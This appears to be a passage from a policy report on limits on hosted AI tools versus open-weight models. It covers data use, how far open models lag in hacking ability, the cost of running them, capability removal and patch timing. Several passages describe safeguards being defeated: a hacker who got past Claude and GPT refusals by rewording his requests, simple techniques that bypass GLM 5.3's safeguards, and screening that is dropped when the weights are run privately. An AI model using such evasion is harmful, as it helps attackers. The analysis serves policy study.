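Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to gather users' conversations that it could replay through Claude. Unlike Moonshot's customers, these users did get their answers from the model they were offered.

Many of the conversations came through services that let developers in the United States and Europe switch between models. A programmer's question could therefore have passed through the switching service, Xiaomi and a reseller before it reached Anthropic. The requests included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, although Anthropic had no sign that they exposed Americans' data.

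Training on free users' conversations is normal when the company discloses it. OpenAI trains on chats from both free and individual paid plans unless the user opts out, but it excludes business customers unless they opt in. In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its free and individual paid plans for permission to train on their conversations. It keeps conversations for up to five years if users allow training, and normally for 30 days if they don't. Paying for Google's API, however, stops the company from using what people type to improve its products.

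People on any plan should therefore check the setting before typing something private. Opting out later stops future use but doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

### Whether paying, training or warnings helps

Paying helps with some tasks and some products, but the people who might need paid access most are the least able to get it. *Using Natural Language Prompts With AI Models for Low-Cost Assistive Software Design* notes that the usual $20 a month may be too much in poorer places, even though OpenAI sells a cheaper plan in India. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that a missing referral does the most harm where doctors are hard to reach.

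Teaching people which kinds of answers to distrust could help them more than upgrading to a paid version. Sourcing aside, the EBU's journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. That gap is much larger than any between free and paid versions in these studies. Answers about fast-moving stories and matters of interpretation had the most problems.

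People could also learn to check their own questions for false assumptions. Suzgun and colleagues altered small details in questions so that some assumed something false, as a person might after misremembering a headline. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Asking "did this happen?" before asking for details should avoid some of these errors. Checking that an answer has links is less useful, because the models that cited sources most often were not reliably the most accurate. No study here tested whether trained users make fewer mistakes. In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, which suggests that many people could be more careful.

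Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 128 high-risk conversations and found 56 in which the answers left out a needed referral to a professional or played down how serious the problem was. Warnings would help with this, but the same warning under every answer would be unnecessary in about four conversations out of five, and people would soon stop reading it. A useful warning has to appear when the risk is high and say what to do, such as going to hospital now.

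A warning may also have to take account of the person. The researchers scored 5,657 conversations again after giving the judge what each user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of those first scored as low-risk were then scored as high-risk. Advice to lift heavy weights, for example, became high-risk once the judge was told that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. ChatGPT could warn that user only if it kept and used their health history. People chatting without an account have not provided that history, and others may not want ChatGPT to keep it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest storing such a profile on the user's own device or letting it expire.

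## Whether open-weight models make limits on hosted tools pointless

People who do not want a provider to keep their history or refuse their requests can run an open-weight model instead. Some critics of tighter access argue that if anyone can download an equally capable model, limits on hosted tools burden honest users and stop nobody. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on securing computer systems.

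The argument that open-weight models make limits on hosted tools pointless depends on four premises. The open-weight model must be as good as the hosted tool at the harmful task, and abusers must be able to use it about as easily as they can open an account. Its safeguards must not stop them, and the same help must be worth as much to them some months later.

The claim that limits don't stop abusers is also in tension with the claim that they burden honest users. If a downloaded model were an easy and equal substitute, honest users refused by a provider could switch to it too, and the limits would do them little harm. Limits are a heavy burden only where the hosted model is better or more convenient, and there they should hinder some abusers as well. The argument is strongest if abusers switch more readily than honest users, for example because a hospital forbids its staff to use unapproved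 software and a criminal has no such rules.

Some limits on hosted tools make sense even when people can download open-weight models. A quota on free accounts, for instance, saves the provider from paying for someone's bulk use.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured overall ability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Moonshot had published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level.

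By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed. An abuser who needed a score of 337 had to wait 64 days for an open-weight model, and no open-weight model had yet matched the 368 scored by Claude Fable 5.2, the leading hosted model.

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found a longer gap in hacking. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that Zhipu's GLM 5.3, then the leading open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the index combines about 15 tests. Most of them measure exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a known weakness.

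The two estimates differ partly because they measure different skills and partly because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were not yet public when Barry made his estimate. Raschka also compared open-weight models only with models the public could use, while Epoch's index includes Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. That model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range three to 13 months), so a developer improving at the usual pace would need much longer than usual to match it.

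Hacking is not always where open-weight models are furthest behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the earlier GLM 5.2 to be about as capable overall as a model from December 2025, but about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. Since GLM 5.2 came out in June, it was about six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM 5.2 and another Chinese model, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

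The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on public ones. Developers may have trained their models on material that resembles the public questions.

An average gap between open-weight and proprietary models can also hide a complete failure at one task. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 41 weaknesses from the Chrome browser's software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice. The best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. K3 therefore couldn't replace them for that task, though it could probably have written spam or a fake dating profile just as well.

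### What it takes to run one

Running the open-weight model Kimi K3 takes far more equipment and work than opening a free account on a hosted tool, which needs only a browser and a few minutes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and Forkast gives the size of its weights as 1.4 terabytes. Holding the weights in memory would take 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, and someone would have to connect the chips and keep them working.

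An abuser who doesn't want to run an open-weight model can pay a company that already hosts it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM 5.3 through paid APIs to attack the Firefox browser in a test. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although preparation and early tests brought the total to more than $100,000. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work. An abuser who did the same would again be using a hosted model, so they would leave a payment record and the company could monitor their account.

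Smaller models need much less equipment. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

| Way of getting help | Equipment | Main cost | Who can see the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free account with a hosted model | A phone or browser | None | The provider |
| Open-weight model run by another company | Any computer | A charge for use | The company running it |
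| Large open-weight model run privately | A group of data-centre chips | Buying or renting the chips | No AI company |
| Small open-weight model run privately | A good graphics card | The card and electricity | No AI company |

Open-weight models may be cheaper for heavy use. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM 5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT‑5.5 at agentic work and cost roughly half as much to run. That saving doesn't matter to someone with a stolen key, who doesn't pay for usage.

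### Which kind criminals use

Nobody has a reliable count of how much AI-assisted crime uses hosted models and how much uses privately run ones. A provider can search its own records for criminal use, but someone who runs a model privately leaves no records with an AI company, so published cases probably overstate the share of AI-assisted crime that relies on hosted models.

Uren describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5.2. The security firm OALABS Research reconstructed the attacks from his files. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT‑5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus flagged nine, and the hacker got what he wanted by rewording the requests. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with a model running on his own computer. But criminals have little reason to set up their own model when hosted ones do so little to stop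 them.

There is some evidence that criminals use open tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is only suggestive, because open-source agent software can still send its requests to a hosted model. The evidence is clearer for sexual images of real people. Cui and colleagues found that open-weight models produced much of the material on one forum.

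The trade in stolen and resold accounts suggests that open-weight models don't make limits on hosted tools pointless. If open-weight models were as good and as convenient, fewer people would pay for illicit access to Claude. Buyers in China can use Kimi and GLM legally, yet many still go to resellers. Most of these buyers seem to want cheap help with ordinary programming, though, so their choices are imperfect evidence of what criminals would do.

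Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that attackers do extra work only when they have to. By September he had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws, and he suspected that old, unpatched ones still worked well for criminals. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects privately run agents to help criminals through many stages of an attack. Both could be right, since a criminal who sees no need for a new kind of attack may still want help with the old kind. If so, stricter limits on hosted tools would push some criminals to do the extra work of setting up a private model, while others would give up.

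### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open-weight model can try to leave dangerous skills out of it. After noticing that Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability rose as its training grew, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed weaknesses in software such as the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that K3 solved 33.3% and an open-weight rival from DeepSeek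 solved 85.7%.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. An attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more often. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the uncut version would succeed on about 54% of attempts and the released version on about 43%. With five attempts instead of three, the released version would solve about 94% of the tasks. No quota applies to a privately run model, so two more attempts would take only computing time. But real tasks differ in difficulty, and the cuts may have left the model unable to solve some of them in any number of attempts.

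Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Outsiders can now test the released weights, but they cannot check the comparison with the uncut version unless Moonshot shares that version.

Other safeguards on open-weight models have done poorly. Zhipu gave GLM 5.3 systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave them out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM 5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time and never worked against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3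 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that government testers also found that Kimi K3 helped with hacking without objection. The premise that an open-weight model's safeguards will not stop a determined abuser is therefore largely true.

### What a few months' delay is worth

Supporters of vetted access reply that even a temporary lead gives defenders time to fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that approved defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models.

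Public records fit that account. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

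The reply holds only if defenders get the model first, find the flaws attackers would otherwise use, and get the fixes installed before an open-weight model catches up. Suppose finding a flaw takes 30 days, fixing it takes another 30, and most users need 60 more to install the update. With a six-month delay, defenders would have about two months to spare. If the open-weight model arrived after 64 days, the update would have been out for only four days and most users would still be exposed. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether open-weight models are two or seven months behind, which is disputed.

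A repair can also help attackers until users receive it. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before releasing them to users. In the test by Ament and colleagues, GLM 5.3 used these changes to work out the flaws and built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. If a repair became public six days before the update, an attacker who needed two days to build an attack would have four days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster.

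The open-weight model also showed some limits in their test. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, despite about $100,000 in computing. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

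Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April. He expected more incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk. GLM 5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of harm. Some people called the rush of serious vulnerability disclosures that followed "Black October". Lambert largely kept his view but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because flaws are counted only when someone reports them, so a rise may mean that defenders are finding and reporting more of them.

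Delay also hinders defenders, since a small team outside the vetted programmes has to wait for an open-weight model just as an attacker does. Zhipu argued that advanced tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to customers approved by a few closed-model companies. Delay also does little against fraud or fake sexual images, because there is no software flaw to repair in the meantime.

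### How copying can shorten the delay

How long open-weight models lag behind hosted ones depends partly on how well providers protect the hosted models. A developer may catch up sooner by distilling a hosted model, and if it then publishes the weights, criminals can use the result without ever having opened an account with the provider. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) summarises an American accusation that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by distillation. Limits on bulk use and fake accounts could hinder distillation, and so delay criminals even if they all preferred open weights.

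Safeguards on particular subjects may lengthen the delay for those subjects. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. That would make sense if ordinary answers were easy to collect but detailed hacking answers were not, and it would fit Anthropic's account of Zhipu giving up on Fable.

K3.1 Pro is a reason to doubt how much such safeguards can achieve. It came out about three months after K3 and did far better on Moonshot's hacking test, even with the security material removed. Moonshot attributes the improvement to a large increase in its own training. If that is right, a developer can give its models many of these skills without copying them from hosted models, and stricter access to hosted models would slow the developer only somewhat.

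There is no published estimate of how many days copying saves. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 64 days to match Fable 5.1. If preventing copying had added 30 days, the delay would have been 94 days, and users in the earlier example would have had 34 days to install the update before the open-weight model arrived, instead of four.
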